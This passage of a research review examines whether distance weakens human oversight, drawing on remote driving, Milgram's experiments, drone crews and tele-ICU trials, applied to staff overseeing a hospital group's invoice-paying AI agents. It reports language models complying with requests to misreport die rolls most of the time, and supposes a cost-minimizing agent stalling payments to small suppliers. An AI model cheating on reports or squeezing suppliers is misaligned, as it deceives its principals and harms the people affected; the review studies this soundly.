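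Some remote drivers report a similar advantage. Hardin and colleagues' interviewees said their screens were sometimes better than the view from the driver's seat, because they could see around the vehicle with less head movement. In a warehouse trial with five people, Mutzenich also concluded that being able to vary the video feeds was a strength of operating a pallet truck remotely.

### Which losses design has repaired

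Designers have done best with field of view and worst with local context.

| What the overseer loses | Available repair | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Field of view | Cameras on all sides, with a headset or a wall of screens | Good for stopped cars and in routine use at airports |
| Depth and sense of speed | Practice, and graphics that show the expected path or braking distance | Drivers adapt over weeks, and want the graphics |
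| Sound | Microphones on the vehicle | Mixed |
| An up-to-date picture | Lower speeds, displays that predict the next image, and cars that drive themselves | Prediction reduced workload in experiments, but most companies don't seem to use it |
| Local context | Training on particular streets or sites | Drivers call it essential, but none of these studies tested it |
| What happened earlier | A timer, a replay or a short summary | Some evidence for timers and alerts |

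Even the fixes that work have drawbacks. Many of Mutzenich's participants found the headset extremely uncomfortable, especially when they turned to look behind them. They spent only 2.5 percent of their viewing time looking backward, although reversing was the right answer in nearly a third of the clips. Looking around can also be slow. Mutzenich describes early trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators started by checking their surroundings and had to wait 18 seconds for the camera to pan before they could drive on.

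A little relevant history may help a remote overseer more than another camera. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell gave people monitoring automated vehicles a timer that showed how long a vehicle had been stationary, and an alert after ten seconds. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. The timer gives an overseer who has just looked at a vehicle one fact that someone watching all along would already know, without improving the view.

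The hospital group could easily make the same repair by showing, next to a flagged payment, when the supplier last changed banks, who asked for the change and whether anyone phoned to confirm it. The contractor would then have much of what the clerk remembers, but still wouldn't know that half the boxes in the storeroom were empty.

The form of the question also matters. A remote assistant who must answer yes or no about an unclear picture may guess. If the assistant can answer "I can't tell", and the car then stays where it is, uncertainty delays the passengers by a few minutes. The contractor could likewise hold a doubtful payment until someone at the hospital has checked the delivery, if the hospital allows it and someone there answers the phone.

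## Whether distance weakens moral engagement

Moral engagement means caring about the people affected and taking responsibility for what happens to them. The worry about remote oversight is that overseers lose some of this when they are far away, even if they have the same information and powers as someone on the spot. For example, a contractor's employee may understand that a blocked payment is genuine and that a ward will soon run out of gloves because of it, yet leave the payment blocked until Monday.

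The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the best-known account of how that could happen. He thought people usually refrain from harming others because they would feel guilty about breaking their own moral standards. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid that guilt without giving up their standards, and he listed eight. People may see the harm as serving a good cause, describe it in mild words, or compare it with something worse. They may hold a superior responsible or spread the responsibility across a group. They may also play down the consequences, think of the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happened.

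Distance plausibly makes only some of these easier. An overseer who never sees the ward can easily play down what happens there, and one who knows its nurses only as a cost-center number can forget that they are people. Holding somebody else responsible is also easier when several people stand between the overseer and the outcome. But euphemisms work equally well at any distance. Bandura's account therefore predicts that distance will do harm when it hides consequences or makes responsibility unclear, and gives little reason to expect physical distance to matter on its own.

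Parts of the account are also hard to confirm. Webber (2014) notes in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing* that earlier studies linked dehumanization to violence, but their weaknesses leave doubt about whether one causes the other.

An overseer's feelings, judgments and actions may not match. One contractor employee might feel terrible about the ward and judge that the payment should go through, but go home without releasing it because the shift is over. Another might feel nothing and release the payment at once because the rules require it. The hospital group mostly needs to know what its overseers will do, but most research on drone crews measures feelings.

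### Milgram's two distances

In 1961 and 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a memory study. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. An experimenter told the teacher to continue. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. In some he changed how close the teacher was to the learner, and in others he took the experimenter out of the room. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) assembled the results from his archive.

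| Where the learner was | Where the experimenter was | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, silent | In the room | 26 of 40 (65 percent) |
| Next room, crying out | In the room | 25 of 40 (63 percent) |
| Same room | In the room | 16 of 40 (40 percent) |
| Same room, with the teacher holding his hand to the shock plate | In the room | 12 of 40 (30 percent) |
| Next room, crying out | Gone, but left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38 percent) |
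| Next room, crying out | Gone, but left a phone number | 9 of 40 (23 percent) |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants acting as teachers obeyed less when the learner was near and more when the experimenter was near. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, covering 740 people, and found that both distances had an effect after adjusting for other differences between the versions. When the experimenter was absent, the odds that a teacher would go to 450 volts were about two thirds lower.

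The conditions in the first four rows differ in more than distance, though. Moving the learner into the room let the teacher see him as well as hear him. Holding his hand to the plate required the teacher to use personal force, which Greene and colleagues found affects moral judgment even when distance does not.

A little-known version of Milgram's experiment suggests that a relationship can matter more than physical distance. Milgram asked 20 people to shock a friend or relative, who sat in the next room as usual. Only three went to 450 volts, a lower rate than among the teachers who had to hold a stranger's hand to the shock plate. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that a clerk who knows the ward staff would care about them even from another building.

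### What the critics found in Milgram's archive

The experiments have serious flaws. Milgram ran the versions separately, with only 20 or 40 people in each, and nearly all the participants were men. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to get people to continue.

Many participants also suspected that the shocks were fake. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed a study of this suspicion that Milgram's assistant carried out but Milgram never published. The study used questionnaires from 656 participants. According to *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019), those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

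This could change the meaning of the results on distance. A man a few feet away may have been more convincing than a voice through a wall. If so, some of the drop from 25 teachers to 16 came from more of them believing the harm was real, rather than caring more about it.

It is hard to know how many teachers really disbelieved. The British Psychological Society describes a study of interviews with 46 people who had gone to 450 volts, in which 72 percent said they hadn't thought the learner was being harmed. But they said so just after the session, when they had good reason to excuse themselves. Playing down the consequences is also one of Bandura's eight ways of avoiding guilt, so their explanation could be an honest report of disbelief or a symptom of moral disengagement.

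The newest criticism is that obedient teachers often broke the rules of the memory test they were supposed to be giving. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recorded sessions. Teachers who went to the end broke the rules in 48 percent of their shock sequences, while those who quit broke them in 31 percent of their sequences before quitting. The obedient teachers' most common violation was reading out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it.

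They may have been trying to shut him out, though a recording can't show why they acted as they did. If so, people separated from a victim by only a wall found a way to distance themselves further.

### One experiment that varied both distances

In 2024, the Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Grzyb tested an arrangement that Milgram never had, with the learner in the same room as the participant and the experimenter outside it. They randomly assigned 160 men and women to this or one of three other arrangements of participant, learner, and experimenter. For ethical reasons, they stopped at the tenth shock, which was labeled 150 volts on the machine.

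Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 69 of 80 people (86 percent) obeyed every instruction when the experimenter was in the room, compared with 59 of 80 (74 percent) when he was elsewhere. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 (71 percent) obeyed, compared with 70 of 80 (88 percent) when he was elsewhere. The first pair of counts adds up to 128 and the second to 127, so one of the counts must be off by one.

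Both effects go in the same direction as Milgram's but are smaller. A gap as large as the one for the experimenter would occur by chance about one time in 20. Many people who obey up to 150 volts would refuse later, so ending the experiment there may have hidden part of the difference.

A hospital clerk is close to the ward that needs the gloves but also to the finance director who wants payments to go out quickly. If the director presses for something harmful, these experiments suggest that closeness to the ward will make the clerk resist and closeness to the director will make the clerk comply. The contractor abroad is far from both. An overseer who sat near the ward but reported to someone outside the hospital would have the advantages of both closeness and distance, a combination the banking studies also support.

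### Killing ladybugs by video

In 2017 Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues published an experiment on whether distance makes it easier to kill. They used a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs, which they chose because people like them. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that 317 students each received ten ladybugs in plastic capsules. The students had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten. The machine was fake and harmed no ladybugs.

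Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room and watched and listened over a video call. Half of the remote group believed the machine was in California, where they were, and the other half believed it was across the country in Virginia.

The remote students killed more ladybugs than those beside the machine, but remote students who thought the machine was in Virginia did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was nearby. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance."

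This is better evidence about overseers than the trolley stories, because the students acted themselves instead of judging someone else's actions. It also separates the effect of physical distance from the effect of working through a screen. A move of a few yards, from the machine to a video link, changed what people did, while a further move of some 2,000 miles made little difference.

It is less clear why the video link mattered. The students could still see and hear the machine, so they were still partly exposed to the consequences. Perhaps the deaths felt less real on a screen, or the students were more willing to believe that the procedure was a trick. Killing a few insects at an experimenter's request is also very different from letting a person come to harm.

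How bad people feel about causing harm may be a poor measure of how much harm they caused. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), students who killed more ladybugs reported fewer negative emotions about the killing. They may have grown used to it, or they may have killed more because it bothered them less to begin with.

Other researchers have kept distance the same and changed only what people knew or saw of the person affected. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) used filters to blur other people's appearance, and participants behaved more selfishly toward those they saw blurred. In five experiments, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked 2,204 people whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few approved when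 the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved when the bystander's identity was unknown.

An overseer who sees "Supplier 4471" is in a similar position to someone who does not know who the bystander is. This would be true wherever the overseer worked, so an organization could weaken its overseers' concern just by replacing names with numbers.

### Letting an AI do the cheating

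People can also be separated from the harm they cause by the number of steps in between. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so a person who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 earned four extra cents.

Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

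| How the rolls were reported | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95 percent |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75 percent |
| The participant chose example data to train the machine | About 50 percent |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 percent |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate and found almost the same rates among those who did. The researchers think vague instructions make cheating easier because a participant can get a dishonest result by turning a dial toward profit, without having to write "if I roll a 2, report a 6" and face what that means.

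The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so about 14 percent of people choosing at random would have been classed as honest. Still, the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the way honesty was measured doesn't explain the whole difference.

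Delegating to a machine instead of a person does not by itself seem to make people more dishonest. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in plain language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

Language models complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. When people were asked to cheat fully, about half refused, although they would have earned more by complying. Köbis and colleagues gave the same kind of request to four language models from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, and the other three complied 98 percent of the time. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did. Newer models may behave differently.

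These participants were giving orders, not overseeing, but the two jobs often overlap. For example, the person who oversees the hospital group's agents may also adjust their settings. A clerk may refuse a manager's order to delay paying small suppliers until they give up on late fees, but an agent told to minimize costs may adopt the same tactic without anyone asking for it. This can happen even when the manager works in the hospital.

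Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports from a game in which a group has to pool its money to avoid a shared loss. People who program an agent have to decide on a policy in advance, which may protect them from the temptation to keep their money during play. Whether delegation improves or worsens behavior therefore seems to depend on what the instructions make people think about.

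### Drone crews and what they see

Drone crews are the best-known example of people who do harm from far away. If distance made people indifferent, killing should not trouble these crews.

In a 2014 survey by the US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, 4.3 percent of 1,084 American drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers compared this with rates of 10 to 18 percent among military personnel returning from deployment and less than 1 percent in drone operators' medical records. The survey rate may be higher than the rate in the records because operators hide symptoms from doctors who can stop them from flying, or because the questionnaire counts some people who aren't ill. Either way, drone operators seem to suffer less than troops returning from a war zone, but far more than they would if distance made them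 indifferent.

In *Not so remote drone warfare*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) reviews this and related work and concludes that drone pilots have mental health problems about as often as pilots who fly in their aircraft. He also quotes a 2019 study by Chappelle and colleagues in which drone operators described "a sense of responsibility and psychological connectedness to the battlefield." Bandura's account would predict the opposite if physical distance were enough to cause disengagement.

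The most detailed evidence comes from Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown Predator and Reaper drones. He interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone with a drone. They were mentally engaged in combat, and none thought flying a drone was like playing a video game. Killing affected them, and more than 20 percent felt both positive and negative emotions about the same strike.

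About 4 percent of those interviewed said they had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of these had tried to hide it from their superiors. Strong feelings therefore changed what crews did in a few cases. The true figure could be higher, since some may have been reluctant to admit this to a fellow officer. The interviews would also have missed people who left drone squadrons because they could not bear the work.

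### How video brings people close

A drone crew may follow one man for weeks. They watch him play with his dog and hang out his laundry, and they learn who his friends are. Then they may kill him and keep the camera on the body to assess the damage. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson calls this mixture of closeness and distance "remote intimacy." In Jeangène Vilmer's terms, the crew are physically distant but perceptually close, and they know more about the man than most soldiers know about an enemy they meet face to face.

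Pilots flying over a target can see little of the harm they cause. The pilot of a French Mirage fighter said that people were "little black dots on the ground" and that he never saw anyone die, only smoke and a crater. He was much closer to his targets than a drone crew in Nevada, but he saw far less than such a crew does of what happened to them.

In Campo's comparisons, crews reacted most strongly when friendly troops were in danger or when a strike harmed or nearly harmed civilians. Crews who had tracked a target for a long time before a strike reacted much like those who had not, and high-definition video made no difference either. These comparisons don't suggest that longer or sharper video creates the attachment. Crews may need to see enough to grasp that a person is at risk, after which more video adds little.

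Members of squadrons that did not usually socialize after a mission were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after their first strike as members of squadrons that did. Colleagues may have helped each other cope, or the squadrons that socialized may also have had better leaders.

Video lets people see the consequences of an attack, but they can also choose to see less. A French image operator told Jeangène Vilmer, "When it is too difficult, we zoom out to protect ourselves." Arming the French drones made the work slightly easier to bear, because the smoke from a bomb hides the bodies, and the crews had seen more when helicopters did the shooting.

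### French crews closer to the war

France, by contrast, stationed its drone crews in the region where they fought. At the time of the interviews in 2020, they worked from an air base in Niamey, Niger, and watched the war on screens much like the Americans'.

France tested flying drones from home in 2014 and decided against it. Its army thinks a soldier who kills should share some of the risk. The French had also seen American crews struggle to move between war and family life on the same day. A deployed crew is also available at all hours, so the job takes fewer people.

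The crews told Jeangène Vilmer that they did not feel they were fighting a remote war, because they had deployed to it. They did not go home to family routines such as the school run. Special forces soldiers they had protected from the air came to meet them, and conversations with local people about marriage and cooking helped them recognize ordinary behavior on camera. What they learned from these conversations is soft information, so being nearby may have improved their understanding as well as their concern.

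However, a pilot who had switched from a Rafale fighter to a drone said he felt no more distant from his targets, since fighter pilots "were already distant before." On this account, deployment changed how crews felt about being at war more than how they felt about their targets.

The French arrangement differed from the American one in other ways. It put the pilot, the camera operator, an intelligence officer and an image analyst in one room and encouraged them to disagree, whereas the American team could be spread over three places. Deployed crews also earned bonuses and medals. Nobody has compared French and American decisions about whom to strike, so the interviews are evidence only about how crews felt.

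Being close enough to see victims' faces does not guarantee concern for them or reliably stop people from killing. Jeangène Vilmer points out that the killers in Rwanda mostly used machetes, and that US Marines shot 24 unarmed civilians at close range in Haditha, Iraq, in 2005. These cases don't prove that distance is harmless, since some of the same people might have killed even more readily from afar.

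### Does distress lead to better decisions?

A crew member who loses sleep over a strike has not become indifferent, but may still have chosen the wrong target. The sleeplessness comes afterwards and may not improve the next decision. Distress could even make decisions worse if it leads people to zoom out, rush or avoid cases they find painful. Content moderators, who review disturbing posts, can also suffer badly from what they see, but their suffering does not prove that they apply the rules correctly. Calm does not guarantee accuracy either, as the mistake over Uruzgan showed.

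The best way to find out whether distance weakens moral engagement is to count civilian casualties. In 2013 Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the US military, reported that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He based the comparison on classified records of the strikes.

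This large difference counts against the idea that being able to watch closely for a long time makes drone crews more careful overall. But distance may not be the cause. Sarah Holewinski, who wrote about the findings with Lewis, emphasized training. Jet pilots had received clear orders and instruction on protecting civilians and had reduced the harm they caused, which suggests that drone crews could do the same without moving closer.

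The two kinds of aircraft may also have had different missions. Suppose that strikes on houses harm civilians 10 percent of the time and strikes on open ground 1 percent of the time, whichever aircraft carries them out. If nine in ten drone strikes hit houses and nine in ten jet strikes hit open ground, drones would harm civilians in 9.1 percent of strikes and jets in 1.9 percent. Drones would look almost five times as dangerous even though their crews were equally careful. These numbers are invented, and outsiders can't check the real ones because the records are classified.

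Lewis's comparison therefore shows that crews can feel deeply involved, as Campo's did, while their service causes more civilian harm per strike than pilots do. It doesn't show that distance makes crews careless, and hardly anyone has studied how the pilots feel.

### Seeing, acting or miles

The version of Milgram's experiment most like overseeing an AI agent did not vary distance. The participant read out the questions while someone else, secretly working for Milgram, gave the shocks. The learner was in the next room and cried out as usual. To protect the learner, the participant would have had to interrupt a process that someone else was carrying out. Haslam and colleagues report that 37 of 40 participants (93 percent) continued to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 who had to press the switch themselves.

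That gap of 30 percentage points is larger than the 23-point gap Milgram found when he moved the learner into the same room. The two gaps are close and the groups were small, so the true order could easily be the reverse. But an overseer of AI agents is nearly always in the position of the person reading the questions, because the agent makes the payment and the overseer only fails to stop it. This fits the experiment in which people who had no real choice while overseeing a drone felt less connected to its crash.

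Geographic distance seems to matter least. Students in Rutchick's study treated Virginia much like California, and drone crews in Nevada could feel closer to their targets than a pilot overhead did. Seeing the people affected and having a direct part in what happens to them both appear to matter more. For an overseer, having a direct part may matter more than seeing, because even participants who heard the screams usually did nothing when another person pressed the switch.

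An overseer of invoice agents sees a supplier number and an amount and, unlike a drone crew with a camera, may never see anyone affected by a mistake. This can be just as true of a clerk who works two floors below the hospital ward. Remote work may still add to the problem. *The Impact of Telecommuting on the Objectification of the Workplace* found that people who work remotely are more inclined to treat colleagues as objects than people who work face to face, and attributes this to psychological distance. But it measured the tendency with a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence of how remote workers treat anyone in practice.

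The hospital group could try to make up for the effects of distance without moving anybody. The screen could show, next to a blocked payment, that the ward has gloves for three more days, and name the person now responsible for the decision. The group could add this note to a random half of blocked payments and measure how long payments in each half stay blocked. It should also count how many fraudulent payments the overseers release, since a reminder of the ward's needs may make them too eager to approve payments.

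## Whether remote overseers step in and are obeyed

One of the contractor's employees may notice the new bank account, suspect fraud and care about the ward, but the fraudster still gets the money unless somebody blocks the payment. The employee has to decide to act, and may then have to persuade someone at the hospital.

Intensive care offers the best evidence on this step. Many hospitals use specialist doctors in another building or city to help treat their sickest patients, and these doctors' powers range from giving advice to taking over treatment. Researchers have tested some of these programs in randomized trials, which are rare in research on oversight.

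### How a remote intensive care unit works

Staff in a remote unit see patients' heart rhythms, blood pressure, test results and ventilator settings on their screens. One team usually covers several hospitals. Where staff monitor patients continuously, software alerts them when a patient's readings get worse. A remote nurse checks the record, switches on a camera in the patient's room and talks to the nurse there. If the patient needs a different drug, a remote intensivist (a doctor who specializes in intensive care) either orders it or asks the local doctor to, and someone at the bedside has to give it.

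Other units don't watch patients between daily rounds, in which a remote intensivist discusses each patient with the local staff by video. *Effectiveness of an intensive care telehealth programme to improve process quality (ERIC)*, by Spies, Paul and colleagues (2023), describes a German program of this kind. A specialist and a nurse used a camera on a cart to inspect the patient, the ventilator and the drug pumps. The program allowed 20 minutes for each round, and local doctors could also call the remote unit at any hour.

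Programs differ most in what the remote doctor may do without asking. *Managed Critical Care* (2023), which uses records from more than 200 US hospitals, describes three levels of authority. The contractor could have similar levels.

| Level | What the remote team may do on its own | A similar power for the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency only | Act in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest | Freeze a payment to an account already linked to fraud |
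| Emergency and best practices | Also start standard treatments | Also freeze any payment that breaks a written rule |
| Full authority | Change treatment as it sees fit | Freeze or release any payment |

Hospitals interpret these levels differently, but at all of them the bedside doctor chooses the level for each patient. This means the doctor whose work the remote team checks also decides how much power the team has.

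### Trials of remote advice

*Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial, TELESCOPE. The researchers studied 30 intensive care units in Brazil where no intensivist routinely led daily rounds, and randomly chose which units would have a remote intensivist lead them on weekdays. The remote staff also met local managers once a month to review the unit's results, and supplied treatment protocols.

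Critical Care Reviews' *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*, a summary of the trial, gives the results for each group.

| | Remote rounds | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,471 | 7,759 |
| On a ventilator at admission | 48.7 percent | 42.2 percent |
| Average stay in intensive care | 8.1 days | 7.1 days |
| Died in the hospital | 41.6 percent | 40.2 percent |

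The patients who got remote rounds stayed a day longer and died slightly more often, but more of them needed a ventilator from the start. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, stays were 8 percent longer with remote rounds, which could be due to chance, and the death rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, with a plausible range from 4.2 points lower to 1.9 points higher. A much shorter stay is unlikely given these results, but remote rounds could still save as many as one patient in 24.

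The remote doctors made 151,723 recommendations, nearly five per visit, and local staff accepted 74 percent of them. But remote visits took place on only 68 percent of the weekdays when they could have, and never on weekends, so patients had one on roughly half their days in intensive care. Nobody watched them remotely between visits. If visits on the missed weekdays would have produced as much advice as the others, local staff received and accepted only about half the weekday advice the program could have given.

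TELESCOPE tested daily advice and monthly feedback, so its results don't show what would happen if a distant doctor watched patients continuously and could change their treatment. Even good advice may fail to shorten a stay, because a patient who is ready to leave intensive care needs a free bed somewhere else. Almost three quarters of the patients arrived after the pandemic began, when the researchers gave COVID-19 protocols to both groups, which made the groups' care more alike.

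More frequent rounds might have helped. In *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*, Midega, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) studied a Brazilian program for COVID-19 and found that patients with more frequent remote rounds were less likely to die and left intensive care sooner. However, the study was retrospective and covered hospitals that had accepted an invitation to join, and units that manage to hold rounds every day are probably better run in other ways too.

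### Better practice without clearly better survival

In the German trial, every unit began with usual care and switched to remote rounds at a randomly chosen time. Spies and colleagues enrolled 1,463 patients in and around Berlin and checked each day whether their care met eight standards. The remote program improved seven of them. The largest change was in managing sedation, pain and delirium, where the share of days that met the standard rose from an estimated 8 percent to 33 percent. Most of the other standards had little room to improve. For example, staff already met the ventilation standard on 95 percent of days, and this rose to 98 percent.

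The remote doctors could not overrule the local doctors, so the German result shows that remote overseers can change what people do without formal power, at least when they talk to the local team every day.

In this study, the seven doctors who judged whether care had met the standards worked in the remote unit and knew which patients had received its help. Spies and colleagues argue that the judgments were objective because they relied on routine records. But the local staff who wrote those records also knew which standards the remote doctors would ask about, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care.

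About 26 percent of patients in each group died within 180 days. The remote group was sicker at the start, and after adjustment its risk of death was 15 percent lower, but chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had not designed the trial to detect an effect on survival. *The impact of an intensive care telemedicine program on weaning*, a secondary analysis of the same trial, covers how staff took patients off ventilators. Staff in the remote group tested more often whether patients could breathe unaided, and patients who came off successfully did so sooner, but the share who came off successfully did not change.

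A second German trial shows how raw death rates can mislead. *An Innovative Telemedical Network to Improve Infectious Disease Management* describes a network of specialists whom local doctors could consult at any time. About 9.8 percent of intensive care patients in the telemedicine group died in the unit, compared with 4.2 percent of the others. But according to Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025), in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, telemedicine went mainly to sicker patients. After adjustment for severity, age and hospital, there was no clear difference in death rates.

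Pscheidl and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of remote intensive care with more than two million patients. Only three were randomized, and those three were too different to combine. The reviewers concluded, based mostly on the TELESCOPE trial, that telemedicine probably makes little or no difference to how long patients stay in intensive care. They found its effect on deaths very uncertain.

A larger remote team might do better than a single doctor. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices* describes a second Brazilian trial, which ran in 25 units from January 2024 to January 2026 and added a team from several professions and a quality program to the daily rounds. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, written for the new trial, suggests that earlier programs may have failed to improve outcomes because they centered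 on the intensivist. The units received all three components together, so a good result won't show which one helped.

### Why the older studies disagree

Most research on remote intensive care compares patients treated before a program began with patients treated afterwards, so its estimates of the program's effect include the effects of anything else that improved in the meantime.

Thomas, Lucke and colleagues (2009), in *Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients With Mortality*, followed about 4,100 patients in six intensive care units of a large US health system. Overall, they found no clear improvement in mortality or length of stay. Sicker patients survived more often after remote monitoring began, while less sick patients did no better or did worse.

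Local doctors mostly kept control of treatment and gave the remote team full authority over only a minority of patients. Kim notes in *Does remote ICU monitoring improve mortality and length of stay?* that the remote team also could not see doctors' orders and progress notes in real time, and relied on the hospitals to fax the notes daily. People who think authority is essential often cite this study, but it can't separate the effects of limited authority from those of limited information.

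Two years later, Lilly and colleagues reported that among 6,290 patients at a US university hospital, the adjusted odds of dying in intensive care fell by 63 percent with remote monitoring. That is an implausibly large effect for a monitoring program on its own. *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care* adds that the odds of dying in the hospital fell by 67 percent for patients admitted after 8 p.m. and by 21 percent, which could be chance, for those admitted during the day. This pattern makes some benefit more believable, because a remote specialist presumably helps most when there is no specialist in the building.

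Lilly's group then studied 118,990 patients in 56 units and found a smaller but substantial reduction in deaths. The Hospitalist lists four practices associated with lower mortality: examining patients within an hour of admission, responding promptly to alerts, following best practices, and having leaders review performance often. A doctor who appears by video once a day can't reliably do either of the first two. This is a reason to expect continuous monitoring to help more than TELESCOPE's rounds, although no randomized trial has confirmed that it does.

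### Does more authority help?

*Managed Critical Care* cites a 2021 review that compared programs in which remote doctors could make decisions with programs in which they only gave advice. The programs that let remote doctors make decisions had fewer deaths in intensive care, but little advantage in total hospital deaths. Some patients may have died later, on an ordinary ward. The programs also differed in other ways, since a hospital that trusts remote doctors to give orders has probably also connected them to its records.

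Two other studies suggest that giving remote doctors full authority adds little benefit. *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* reports that fewer patients died in intensive care after a remote program began. The remote doctor could act only in urgent situations or follow approved treatments for about half the patients, but could write any order for the rest. Results were similar in both groups, though the paper doesn't give the figures. In Japan, *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* found lower mortality even though on-site doctors made the final decisions, but it did not adjust for differences between patients.

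The largest direct comparison, in *Managed Critical Care*, covers 69,922 patients whose remote team had the same level of authority throughout their stay. The odds of dying in the hospital were 25 percent higher when the remote team had more than emergency powers, after adjustment for age, severity and other factors.

The researchers think bedside doctors gave the remote team more power over patients who were getting worse. This is plausible, and something similar happened in the second German trial. But patients at all three levels had similar severity scores on admission, and the study left out 12,127 patients whose level changed during their stay. That group would include most patients whose doctor raised the level because they had deteriorated. The explanation therefore works only if doctors could tell from the beginning which patients would do badly, even though the severity scores didn't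 show it. Experienced doctors may well be able to do this, but the study can't confirm it. The study concludes that remote authority is harmless, but its data don't establish whether it harms patients.

In the same study, doctors who were only consulting on a patient had about 2.4 times the odds of granting the remote team more than emergency powers, compared with doctors in charge of the patient. The consulting doctors may have seen sicker patients, but the researchers also suggest that they may have been less invested in the patient or wanted to avoid liability. If so, remote teams get the most freedom where local doctors are least involved, and may lack a well-informed colleague to correct them.

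Researchers would need to assign levels of authority at random to settle the question. Pscheidl and colleagues looked for studies that compared one kind of telemedicine with another and found none that qualified. Until someone runs such a trial, the best case for giving remote doctors authority applies only to emergencies, when a patient can die while staff look for a local doctor. When a decision can wait until the next day's round, a remote doctor whom colleagues respect may do about as well without that authority.

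### Why some hospitals ignore remote staff

Remote intensive care seems to reduce deaths at some hospitals and not at others. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* cites a study of more than 500 US hospitals in which deaths fell overall but fell significantly at only a minority of the hospitals that adopted it. The overall result is also in dispute, since Pscheidl and colleagues report slightly higher mortality from what appears to be the same study.

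Kahn, Rak and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Intensive Care Unit Telemedicine Effectiveness*, studied why the effects of remote monitoring differed between intensive care units. They chose ten units where deaths had fallen, risen or stayed the same after remote monitoring began. They spent 460 hours observing staff at these units and the six remote centers that served them, and conducted 222 interviews.

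Becker's Hospital Review's *3 key factors to predict ICU telemedicine efficacy* summarizes findings on what makes remote intensive care effective. Leaders mattered because they defined the remote unit's role and settled conflicts between the remote and bedside teams. The other two factors were whether bedside staff thought the unit was useful and how each hospital organized the work, including how much it allowed the unit to do. Formal authority was therefore only part of the explanation, and a hospital could grant it without persuading its nurses to answer the remote doctor's call.

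Ten units are too few to show which factor matters most. The causation may also be reversed, because nurses are likely to value a remote team that has already helped save some of their patients.

*Communication and role clarity inform TeleICU use* reports interviews with 19 bedside nurses and 13 remote nurses in one long-running remote intensive-care program. The bedside nurses used the remote unit inconsistently when communication was poor or roles were unclear. Physical distance may also directly make people less likely to follow instructions, as it seemed to when Milgram's experimenter left the room.

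Local staff are sometimes right to reject remote advice. The Brazilian staff rejected about 40,000 recommendations, and nobody has reported how many of them were good advice. A local doctor may know that the patient's family has decided against further treatment, or that the hospital has run out of the recommended drug. Following remote advice can also do harm, as when a Waymo car in Austin accepted a remote agent's wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus. Hospitals should therefore ask staff to give a reason when they reject advice, rather than simply try to raise the share they accept.

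### Four reasons a problem goes unstopped

A remote team can fail because it doesn't notice a problem, hesitates to act on it, lacks permission to act, or gives an instruction that local staff ignore. A death rate doesn't show which of these failures occurred, which is one reason these studies are hard to interpret.

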